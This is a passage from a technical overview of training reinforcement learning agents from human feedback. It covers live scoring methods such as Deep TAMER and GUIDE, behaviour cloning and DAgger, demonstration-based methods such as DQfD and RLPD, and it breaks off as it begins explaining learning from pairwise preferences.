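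The last addition is a feedback replay buffer, which stores every score together with the steps it might refer to. The network learns from each new score immediately, so that the trainer sees an effect, and also from a random batch of stored scores every 10 steps. Trainers gave a score about once every 25 steps. In a 15-minute session, the buffer adds about 1,800 updates from stored scores to the roughly 1,000 triggered by new ones.

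### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested the method on Atari Bowling, a game that the leading agents of the time played poorly. The player moves the bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Agents without human help scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after 50 to 100 million training steps.

Nine people each played two games, so that the researchers could measure their skill, and then practised scoring an agent for 10 minutes. The researchers reset the agent, and the person trained it again for 15 minutes, giving on the order of 1,000 scores. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own game scores after 7 minutes. By the end they had also passed the professional tester whose results are used as the human reference scores for Atari. Six of the nine agents played better than the people who had trained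 them.

Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screens, but the agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning agents also failed in the same 15 minutes. Deep TAMER did better than the previous best Bowling agent, which had learned from human demonstrations.

This is good evidence that a person can train an agent to play better than they can. The trainers had only two games of practice, so their scores were fairly easy to beat, but the professional's was harder. Bowling also favours the agent because it rewards precise repetition. A person may recognise a good throw but be unable to reproduce it, while a program can repeat it on every turn.

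The agents learned from little experience, though probably more than the few thousand steps Warnell and colleagues describe. At 20 steps a second, 15 minutes of training comes to about 18,000 steps, not counting the random play used to train the encoder. The agents outperformed their trainers after about 8,400 steps.

### A delay window that suited the game

The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so their scores usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin, within the 4-second window. In a smaller comparison by Warnell and colleagues, eight people trained agents using the narrower distribution of delays that Knox and Stone had suggested, and the agents did worse. That distribution gives actions more than 2 seconds old only about 1 per cent of the credit, compared with about half under the wider window.

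The right window therefore depends on the task, and someone has to choose it in advance. Warnell and colleagues tried no other games and, apart from this comparison, no other settings, because human trainers' time was scarce.

The trainers' habit of waiting also makes the result harder to explain. A person who scores a throw after counting the pins is mostly reporting an outcome that the game already records. Some of the gain may have come from the rest of the design, which included a compact view of the screen, a window that connects the outcome to the throw, and an agent that looks for the best immediate score. A useful comparison would have been an agent with the same design that learned from the pin count instead of human scores, but Warnell and colleagues did not include one.

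### What Bowling takes without a person

Later agents did learn the game alone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives scores of 23 for a random player and 161 for the human reference. Its agent, DreamerV3, scored 250 after 200 million frames. MEME, the agent Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues presented in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), reached 262 with the same amount of data. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, scored 260 in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). *Thinker* (2023) reports that MuZero's Atari results took 20 billion frames of training.

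Agents still do badly with less data. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five agents after 10 million frames, and none came close to the human reference. Results in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) show that even 200 million frames are not always enough.

| Agent, without human help | Frames of play | Bowling score | Source |
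|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 29 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| MR.Q | 10 million | 59 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 101 | *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* |
| BTR | 200 million | 47 | Clark and colleagues |
| MuZero | 200 million | 133 | *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* |
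| DreamerV3 | 200 million | 250 | *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* |
| MEME | 200 million | 262 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 260 | *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 240 | Kapturowski and colleagues |

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark. It trained on 90 billion frames, equal to more than 47 years of continuous play. Luck can also affect how well an agent learns a game. *Agent57* (2020) reports that a related agent averaged 162 in Bowling, with a spread of plus or minus 100.

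DreamerV3 passed the human reference between 10 and 200 million frames. Deep TAMER's 18,000 steps correspond to at most about 72,000 frames if the game held each action for four frames. Human scoring therefore used at least a hundred times less live experience on this game than a strong modern agent, and possibly several thousand times less. Savings this large are no longer typical of Atari, because agents now learn an average game quickly on their own. Warnell and colleagues picked a game that was unusually hard for machines and easy for people to judge. They also stopped training at 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether their trainers could have brought an agent to a score of 250.

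The hardware argument has weakened more since 2017, when Warnell and colleagues wrote that running 10 million simulator steps while a person gave feedback required extremely powerful machines. Clark and colleagues can now train an agent on 200 million frames in less than a day on one high-end desktop computer. Their addition to BTR, which gives it a longer memory of past screens, improved its typical Atari score by 36 per cent. A day of computing on such a machine replaces the human trainer in many games, but not yet reliably in Bowling, where the score fell from 47 to 31 with the addition.

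### Combining human scores with the task's own reward

People help most at the start and the task's own reward helps most in the long run, so it makes sense to use both. Knox and Stone proposed this in 2009. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they had the agent learn first from a person and then from the environment's reward.

The simplest way to combine the task's reward with a person's score is to add them, as Thomaz and Breazeal did in 2006 with an agent in a virtual kitchen. Knox and Stone objected that the two numbers contain different information. The reward measures what just happened, while a person's score already reflects what they expect to happen later. An agent that adds up future scores may therefore count the same expected outcomes several times.

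Other designs keep the two apart until the agent has to act. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe DQN-TAMER, which trains a DQN agent on the game's reward and a TAMER agent on the person's scores, side by side, and acts on a weighted average of their policies. Someone has to choose the weights. In Advise, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, the weighting depends on how much evidence the person has given. Suppose the person is right with probability $C$ and has marked action $a$ "right" $\Delta$ more times than "wrong". The probability that the action is good is then

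$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The agent multiplies this by the probability $P_q(a)$ with which it would have chosen the action from its own experience, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{P_q(a)\,P_c(a)}{\sum_{a'} P_q(a')\,P_c(a')}$$

Suppose the person's feedback is correct 80 per cent of the time, and they have twice marked moving right as correct and twice marked moving left as wrong. $P_c$ is then 0.94 for right and 0.06 for left. If the robot's own experience favours left by 70 to 30, it will go right about 87 per cent of the time. If later experience favours left by 99 to 1, it will go right about 14 per cent of the time. The person's marks steer the robot early on, but strong evidence from the environment can still outweigh them.

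*FRESH* (2020) returned to reward shaping for tasks with complex input. People, who need not be experts, mark both states and actions as good or bad. They can also answer that they are not sure, or skip the rest of an attempt once they think they have given enough feedback, so the system treats fewer guesses as judgments.

### GUIDE and its fifty untrained trainers

Zhang and colleagues, who built GUIDE, note that most earlier studies of live scoring had fewer than 10 participants, often including the designers. For their own study, they recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithms or the tasks and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing.

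GUIDE also replaces the two keys with a mouse pointer, which the person moves up and down a window to show how good the current behaviour looks. The system reads a value at every step. Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing the right key distracts people, and that a choice between good and bad leaves out everything in between. Because the signal is continuous, they could drop Deep TAMER's delay window and shift all scores back in time by a fixed amount, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other tasks. They chose these delays by testing the system on themselves.

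At each step, GUIDE adds the person's score to the environment's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, then trains on the total as if it were any other reward. Knox and Stone had advised against this kind of addition, which also gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. In one task, the agent loses 1 point per step until it finds a treasure. If the person's approval added 1 point per step, the agent would no longer have a reason to hurry.

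People tire, so a second network learns to predict the person's scores as they give them. After 10 minutes the person stops, and this network supplies the scores for another 10 minutes of training. Zhang and colleagues showed examples of sensible predictions on new attempts, but did not measure the network's separate contribution.

The experiments used three tasks with visual input. In Find Treasure, the agent has up to 15 seconds to search a partly visible maze. Hide-and-Seek takes place in a similar maze, but the target runs away. The third task is a modified version of Bowling.

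In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of DDPG without a person, and up to 50 points higher than that of an improved version of Deep TAMER. It also matched the performance of agents trained without a person in half the training time. These figures may slightly overstate the method's advantage. Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, and across all 50 participants the lead over Deep TAMER was at most 40 points. The 30-point gain over DDPG may therefore also come from the top 15. Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE beat DDPG by a large margin for the whole group.

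Part of the gain came from better exploration. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agent had uncovered at each point in an attempt. After two minutes of human scoring, GUIDE's agents were already searching more efficiently than the plain ones. They kept this lead for the first 10 minutes, but later the two groups explored about equally well. This fits the idea that human scores mainly help an agent learn sooner what it would eventually learn alone, at least for exploration. All the agents had the same 20 minutes of training, but in a simulator that runs faster than real time, the plain ones could have had many more hours of practice without using any more human time.

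In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, with GUIDE only slightly ahead of DDPG. In GUIDE's version of the game, a single action sets the ball's starting position, the point at which it begins to curve and the direction of the curve. The agent makes 10 decisions per game and is rewarded straight after each roll with the number of pins it knocked down, so a person has little to add. Deep TAMER's success in 2017 came in the original game, where the agent has to act about 20 times a second and find out which of those actions sent the ball in the right direction. The difference suggests that human scores saved so much data there more by solving the credit assignment problem than by conveying knowledge of bowling.

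People who scored higher on the cognitive tests tended to train better agents, and tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. In Hide-and-Seek, where the situation changes quickly, people with faster reflexes did better. Live judging still requires some of the same abilities as performing the task, though it may take less skill. In the mazes, more people reached any given level of performance with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER, so GUIDE, the newer method, depends less on a talented trainer.

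### Live scores without a keyboard or a clock

In newer studies, researchers mostly try to make scoring easier for the person. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns GUIDE's live scores into comparisons between moments that are close together in time. Other researchers have removed the scoring controls entirely.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. People's brains produce a recognisable signal when they notice an error, and a classifier trained to detect it gave a robot feedback as a person watched. The classifier made many mistakes, but when it was more accurate than chance, the robot often performed about as well as it did with a dense reward written by hand. The robot also stayed closer to the ideal path than one that learned from a sparse reward,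 though its paths were slightly less efficient than those learned from the dense reward. It learned even from people whose brain signals were harder to decode. These results support the original case for live scoring in one respect, by showing that a frequent signal can be useful even when many individual scores are wrong.

It's less clear that such systems will work for a new user without preparation. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) used a different technique, fNIRS, which measures blood flow in the brain with light. The researchers' models could estimate from an observer's brain activity how well an agent was doing, but most did badly on a new person or task. fNIRS signals also lag behind events, and the researchers had not yet used them to train an agent in real time.

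People can also score recordings instead of a live agent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of up to 200 steps from two simulated control tasks, in sessions of about an hour. The researchers trained a reward model on each person's ratings, then used it to train new agents. With recordings, the person does not have to keep up with the agent, and no one has to guess which action a late key press refers to. But the researchers first had to train an agent for 1,000 episodes on one task and 1,500 on the other to produce the clips, and the new agents needed further practice to learn from the reward model. That much practice is easy to get in a simulator, but on a physical robot every attempt takes time and causes wear, so scoring the first few minutes live may still be the better choice.

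## The case for demonstrations

A score can show an agent that its last action was bad, but the agent still has to find a better one, which a demonstration provides. In the 10-step task with four choices per step, ten recorded actions replace about 1.4 million steps of random search. The saving is larger for a robot arm whose actions each consist of seven numbers, six for moving the hand and one for the gripper. If each number had only three possible settings, the arm would have 2,187 possible actions at every step. A person showing it how to lift a can picks one of them at each step.

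Demonstrations also help the agent avoid a long period of bad behaviour. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) points out that deep reinforcement learning usually finds a good policy only after millions of steps of very poor performance. This is harmless in a simulator, but not in a vehicle or a data centre. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) likewise explains that real robots should start from demonstrations because random exploration is impractical on hardware.

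People often already have the skill needed to give demonstrations. Sometimes recordings already exist, because many companies log how their systems ran under an earlier controller. In one project that Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2021 survey, a hiker walked along forest trails wearing cameras. A small drone learned to fly down a trail by itself from the images and the hiker's walking directions, so the hiker did not need to know how to fly a drone.

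### How behaviour cloning works

Behaviour cloning treats a recording as a set of labelled examples, with the state as the question and the person's action as the answer. A network $\pi$ learns to give the recorded actions a high probability by minimising

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

over $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each. An action to which the network gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11, and at 1 it adds nothing. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, researchers often use the squared distance between the network's action and the person's.

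The network learns only about states that the person visited. Suppose the five-square corridor had a side room. A person walking to the charger would never enter it, so the recording would contain no example of how to get out. An agent trained on that recording might stay in the room if it entered by mistake.

### Why small copying errors grow

Researchers call this problem compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on it that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let $J$ be the total cost of a policy over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the copy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

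$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. For 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the extra cost is at most $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. No policy can cost more than 100 over 100 steps, so a copy that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time has no guarantee at all.

The worst case is possible because $\epsilon$ is an average. A copy that always chose wrongly on the first step and correctly in the other 99 states on the expert's path would have a measured error of 1 per cent. If that first mistake took it to a state outside its training data, it could fail on all 100 steps.

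A more typical copy has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at every step. If it never recovers from a mistake, it spends an average of 37 steps of a 100-step task in failure. In a 10-step task the average is about half a step, so making the task ten times longer increases the time spent in failure about 70 times.

### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

The obvious remedy is to show the copy how to recover. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

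1. The expert performs the task, and a network learns to copy the recordings.
2. The network performs the task, and the system records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The system adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the network again.

The loop then returns to step 2, and the network that performs best in testing becomes the final policy. Its guarantee is

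$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The error $\epsilon_N$ is now measured on the states that the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of 5, then a 1 per cent error rate over 100 steps adds about 5 to the total cost, plus a constant.

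| Extra cost at a 1% error rate | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have no after-effects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copy never recovers from a mistake | 0.5 | 11 | 37 |
| Upper bound for plain copying | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| Upper bound for DAgger with $u = 5$, without the constant | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The growth is linear only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a network that can fit all the collected examples well.

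Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering five times a second, for about 1,000 examples per lap. Additional ordinary demonstrations did not help a policy that simply copied them, because a good driver's laps all look alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, which took about 50 minutes of labelling. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that simply copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of standing next to one, which DAgger's later rounds supplied.

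The price is human time. The expert has to stay available throughout training and label states that they might never have reached themselves.

### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that long tasks often don't require repeated labelling, although the old bound had suggested that they did. They consider the probability $\rho$ that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, rather than counting errors step by step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, this probability is the same whether the expert or the copy is in control, because their paths are identical until they first disagree. A copy that rarely departs from the expert in the recordings therefore rarely departs when it acts alone.

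If the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, the copy loses at most $R\rho$. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss above makes $\rho$ shrink in proportion to the number of demonstrations:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is total reward rather than cost, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. If success earns a reward of 1, a 1,000-step task needs no more demonstrations than a 100-step one unless it requires a more complicated policy. If every step earns a reward, $R$ equals the number of steps and the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger.

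This is consistent with the old bound. A copy with a 1 per cent error rate per step may depart from the expert in every 100-step attempt. If it departs in only 1 attempt in 100, with one wrong action each time, its error rate per step is 0.01 per cent. The old bound then also allows an extra cost of $100^2 \times 0.0001 = 1$. Foster and colleagues add that reaching such a low error rate need not take more demonstrations as the task gets longer. In their tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

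The proof assumes that a single network chooses the action at every step and can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under these assumptions, no method of querying the expert can do better across all problems. DAgger could still help if each step had a separate policy. An expert who sometimes acts differently in the same state is also harder to copy. With such an expert and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert.

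Human players do not fit these assumptions well. Foster and colleagues used trained agents as their experts. Networks that Hester and colleagues trained on human play could not perfectly predict the person's actions in most games, even on their training recordings. People may rely on information that the agent's input leaves out. The newer theory therefore removes the general argument against plain copying, but DAgger can still be useful. *USER* (2026), a robot training system, still includes a descendant of it called HG-DAgger.

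Continuous actions are also hard to imitate, because a network that can exactly match a person's choice between left and right will always be slightly off when it copies the angle of a joystick. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances normally die out. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings of the expert and produces a smooth policy without elaborate randomness.

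Robot engineers already use techniques that avoid this problem. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed two of them in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In action chunking, the network chooses several actions from one observation and carries them all out before observing again, so it reacts less often to its own small errors. This is enough if the system is stable without correction, as a robot arm tends to be when a built-in controller pulls it towards each commanded position. For less stable systems, engineers can add random noise to the expert's movements during recording, so that the data include the expert correcting small deviations. On a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as repeated labelling. On a simulated humanoid, repeated labelling sometimes did worse, partly because the early copies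 moved so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

### Demonstrations as a head start

An agent that only copies demonstrations cannot learn from reward. Hester and colleagues combined copying with trial and error in DQfD, which trains a Q-learning agent on recorded play before letting it practise.

Ordinary Q-learning works badly on recordings alone. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, but a demonstration shows only one action per state. The estimates for the others are still arbitrary, and some are bound to be too high. DQfD therefore adds a margin loss:

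$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose a person moved right in the corridor, and the untrained network estimates 0.5 for right and 0.6 for left. The loss is $0.6 + 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.9$. It falls to zero once the estimate for right is at least 0.8 above the one for left.

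During 750,000 updates of pre-training, the agent minimises the margin loss together with the Q-learning errors over one step and over ten steps. A small penalty on large network weights discourages it from memorising the demonstrations. When the agent starts to play, it stores its own experience in a replay buffer and overwrites the oldest when the buffer is full, but it never deletes the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so the agent can learn to prefer other actions where its own experience supports them.

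Hester and colleagues had a person play each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. The recordings contained 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play at four frames per step. In the first million steps of practice, their agent, DQfD, did better than a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games. The other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also set records on 11 games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It scored 40,908 on Private Eye, compared with a previous best of 15,807. On Montezuma's Revenge, simply loading the demonstrations into the replay buffer worked much less well than DQfD.

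The 83 million steps are now mainly of historical interest, because newer agents learn a typical Atari game far faster without human help. But these agents still score close to zero on Private Eye after 100,000 steps. DQfD trained for up to 200 million steps, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that demonstrations help most where the reward is hardest to find. In the most difficult games, DQfD also sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on.

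### What replaced DQfD

DQfD's margin loss corrects only the most overrated alternative to the demonstrated action in each state. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that corrects every alternative whose estimated value comes too close to the demonstrated action's. This version worked considerably better on block-building tasks with many possible actions.

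*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) introduced a simpler method called RLPD. Half of every training batch comes from earlier data, such as demonstrations, and half from the agent's new experience. RLPD normalises the signals inside the network, instead of imposing a margin, to keep estimates for untried actions from growing uncontrollably. It performed up to 2.5 times better than earlier methods. *SERL* (2024) applied RLPD to physical robots, and *USER* uses the same half-and-half mixture.

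Other recent methods first train a policy to imitate the demonstrator and then build on it. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several of these methods on tasks with sparse rewards. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) presents another, DICE-RL, for long robot tasks in which unrestricted exploration would fail.

| Method | Use of the demonstrations |
|---|---|
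| DQfD | Pre-trains on them with a margin loss and keeps them permanently |
| RLPD | Draws half of each training batch from them |
| IBRL | Trains a copy that proposes actions and helps to estimate their value |
| DSRL | Freezes a copy and learns which random inputs make it act well |
| ResFiT | Learns corrections to the copy's actions |
| DICE-RL | Keeps exploration close to what the copy might do |
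| Q2RL | Extracts Q-values from the copy to start trial and error |

### How much practice each demonstration saves

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a mathematical account of the saving. The agent first learns a copy $\pi^{BC}$ by behaviour cloning. It then practises with a penalty for straying from the copy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}(s_1) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{traj}}(\pi, \pi^{BC})$$

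The second term measures how differently the two policies act over a whole attempt, and $\lambda$ sets how tightly the copy restrains the agent. With $N$ demonstrations, the number of practice attempts needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^6 S^3 A^2}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

for a task with $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. Twice as many demonstrations halve this number. They also justify a larger $\lambda$, because the copy deserves more trust. The absolute saving shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Going from one to two removes half the practice, while going from 100 to 101 removes about 1 per cent.

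The result is useful for showing this trend, but not for predicting how many attempts a task will take. For the 10-step task, which has 11 states if all failures count as one, the formula gives more than 20 billion attempts after one demonstration, while random search needs about a million. The proof also requires a demonstrator whose performance is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible.

### Inferring a reward from what people do

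Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is best, then trains an agent on that reward. Because the agent practises in the environment, it can learn to recover from its mistakes, which an agent trained only to copy recorded demonstrations may never learn to do.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule for choosing between them. Early algorithms were also slow because they solved a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward they tried. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids this by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's actions from the demonstrator's, while training the agent to produce actions that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. Huang, Juan and colleagues (2021) note in *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning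 from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback* that GAIL seldom surpasses its demonstrations.

Recent work uses the idea to repair large robot policies. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, start from a problem with fine-tuning. When trial and error begins, the agent's value estimates are still poor, so the first updates often destroy the skill it copied and it has to learn it again. They avoid this by deriving the reward from a copy:

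$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the copy, $p$ gives every action the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. If the copy moves right with probability 0.9 in a corridor with two actions, then with $\alpha = 1$ the reward is about +0.59 for moving right and −1.61 for moving left. In an unfamiliar state, the copy gives both actions equal probability, so the reward for each is 0. The agent therefore has a reason to return to states that the person showed. If the copy were the best policy, this reward would be a shaped version of the true reward in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell.

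Scherer and colleagues applied the method to pi-0.5, a large robot policy trained on demonstrations. The method kept or improved the policy's performance on six simulated tasks and reached at least 90 per cent success on five of them. On a real robot, it needed less than 30 minutes of practice. The reward contains only information from the demonstrations, so it can teach a robot to stay close to good human behaviour, but probably not to find a better way of doing the task.

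### What robot demonstrations cost

Language models learned from text that people had already written. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that robots have no comparable public stock of recordings, so companies have to make their own. In teleoperation, which is still common, a person uses controls to move a robot through the task while the system records its camera footage and joint movements. Some companies run large centres where people do this all day.

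Each recording occupies a robot as well as a person. The controls are also clumsy and often give the operator no sense of touch, which makes delicate tasks hard to demonstrate. According to Potter, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. When *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) was published, the largest open collection contained over a million recordings from 22 types of robot, but even models trained on it usually needed new demonstrations for each new setting.

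A person with a hand-held gripper can record demonstrations without a robot. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* collected more than 40,000 demonstrations this way and tested the resulting policies over 15,000 times on real robots. About 90 per cent of the recordings were usable. The variety of places and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. With 32 training places, going from about 50 to about 100 demonstrations in each made almost no difference. With 32 different bottles, about 15 demonstrations per bottle did nearly as well as 118. With only 8 bottles, using fewer demonstrations per bottle gave clearly worse results.

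They therefore recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, or 1,600 in total. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to fold towels and unplug chargers in new places with about 90 per cent success. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the two tasks took 20 hours of human time. The flattening resembles what Ross and colleagues saw in the racing game, where extra laps along the same line did not teach the kart how to recover.

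A program can also create some of the variety in the demonstrations. Several of the tasks Scherer and colleagues used came with 200 demonstrations that a program had generated from 10 originals. But this requires a simulator, and nobody can record every situation in advance. Operators who try to demonstrate recoveries have to guess which mistakes the robot will make. Scherer and colleagues call it an open question whether trial and error takes less data than collecting more demonstrations.

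### When people cannot show the task well

Copying demonstrations limits what an agent can achieve. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) attributes this limit to the quality of the demonstrations and how many situations they cover. Go is the standard example. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey describes how a program that learned only by playing itself beat an earlier one that had started from expert human games.

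Researchers who use demonstrations reply that copying is only the starting point. An agent that also learns from reward can improve on its teacher, as DQfD did on 14 of 42 games, while agents trained only to imitate did worse than the teacher on all of them. Go is also unusually well suited to learning without demonstrations, because a program can easily play millions of games and every game ends with a clear result. A robot that explores at random may break something before it earns its first reward. This reply is convincing for tasks with a measurable outcome, but it doesn't apply when demonstrations are the only source of information about the goal.

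A demonstrator does not have to be very good. In Breakout and Pong, the person who recorded games for Hester and colleagues played much worse than an agent trained without demonstrations, but DQfD still learned to beat the best recording. In Road Runner, agents discover a way of scoring that people do not use. The human recordings gave DQfD a lead for the first 36 million steps, and it still matched the unaided agent afterwards. The demonstrator can also be a program, like the planner that played Super Mario Bros. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives reasons to look beyond demonstrations, including the cost of recording them, the mistakes people make, and the lack of human experts for some tasks. Demonstrations are unavailable when neither a person nor an existing program can do the task even badly.

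Demonstrations are harder to give when the agent's body is unlike a human's. A hand-held gripper solves this problem for a two-fingered robot, because the person and the robot move the same tool. Other researchers train agents on videos of people, but these don't show which commands a robot should send, so the agent has to work them out and allow for the difference between the two bodies. There may be no suitable tool or video for a simulated creature with many joints and no human counterpart. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues consider it more natural to show a person two attempts and ask which is better.

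## The case for comparing pairs of behaviour

Almost anyone can watch two short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and pick the one that looks more like a backflip, even though nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the robot's body and it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers later adapted the method to train language models.

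"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" argues that a person who compares clips only has to recognise good behaviour, so people with no skill at the task can teach it. The paper also reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots.

Comparisons can also convey goals that nobody knows how to write down. A programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to express the goal in terms of the robot's sensors, and the robot may then earn a high reward without doing what the programmer wanted. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker from a standard benchmark got the maximum score from a hand-written reward while walking on one leg, but after 200 human comparisons it walked on both.

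### From clips to a reward

The agent never receives the task's own reward. It learns in a loop:

1. The agent practises, and the system cuts clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or answers that they can't tell. The system discards the "can't tell" answers.
3. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices.
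4. The agent practises again, with the reward model's output as its reward at every step.

The loop then repeats with clips of the agent's newer behaviour. The stages run at the same time, so the agent does not have to wait for the person.

The reward model gives each step a predicted reward $\hat r$, and a clip's total $R$ is the sum over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

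$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 per cent. If the totals are equal, it is 50 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's choices more probable. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P$, where $P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. If the model's reward totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the loss is 0.31 if the person prefers clip 1 and 1.31 if they prefer clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the model more.

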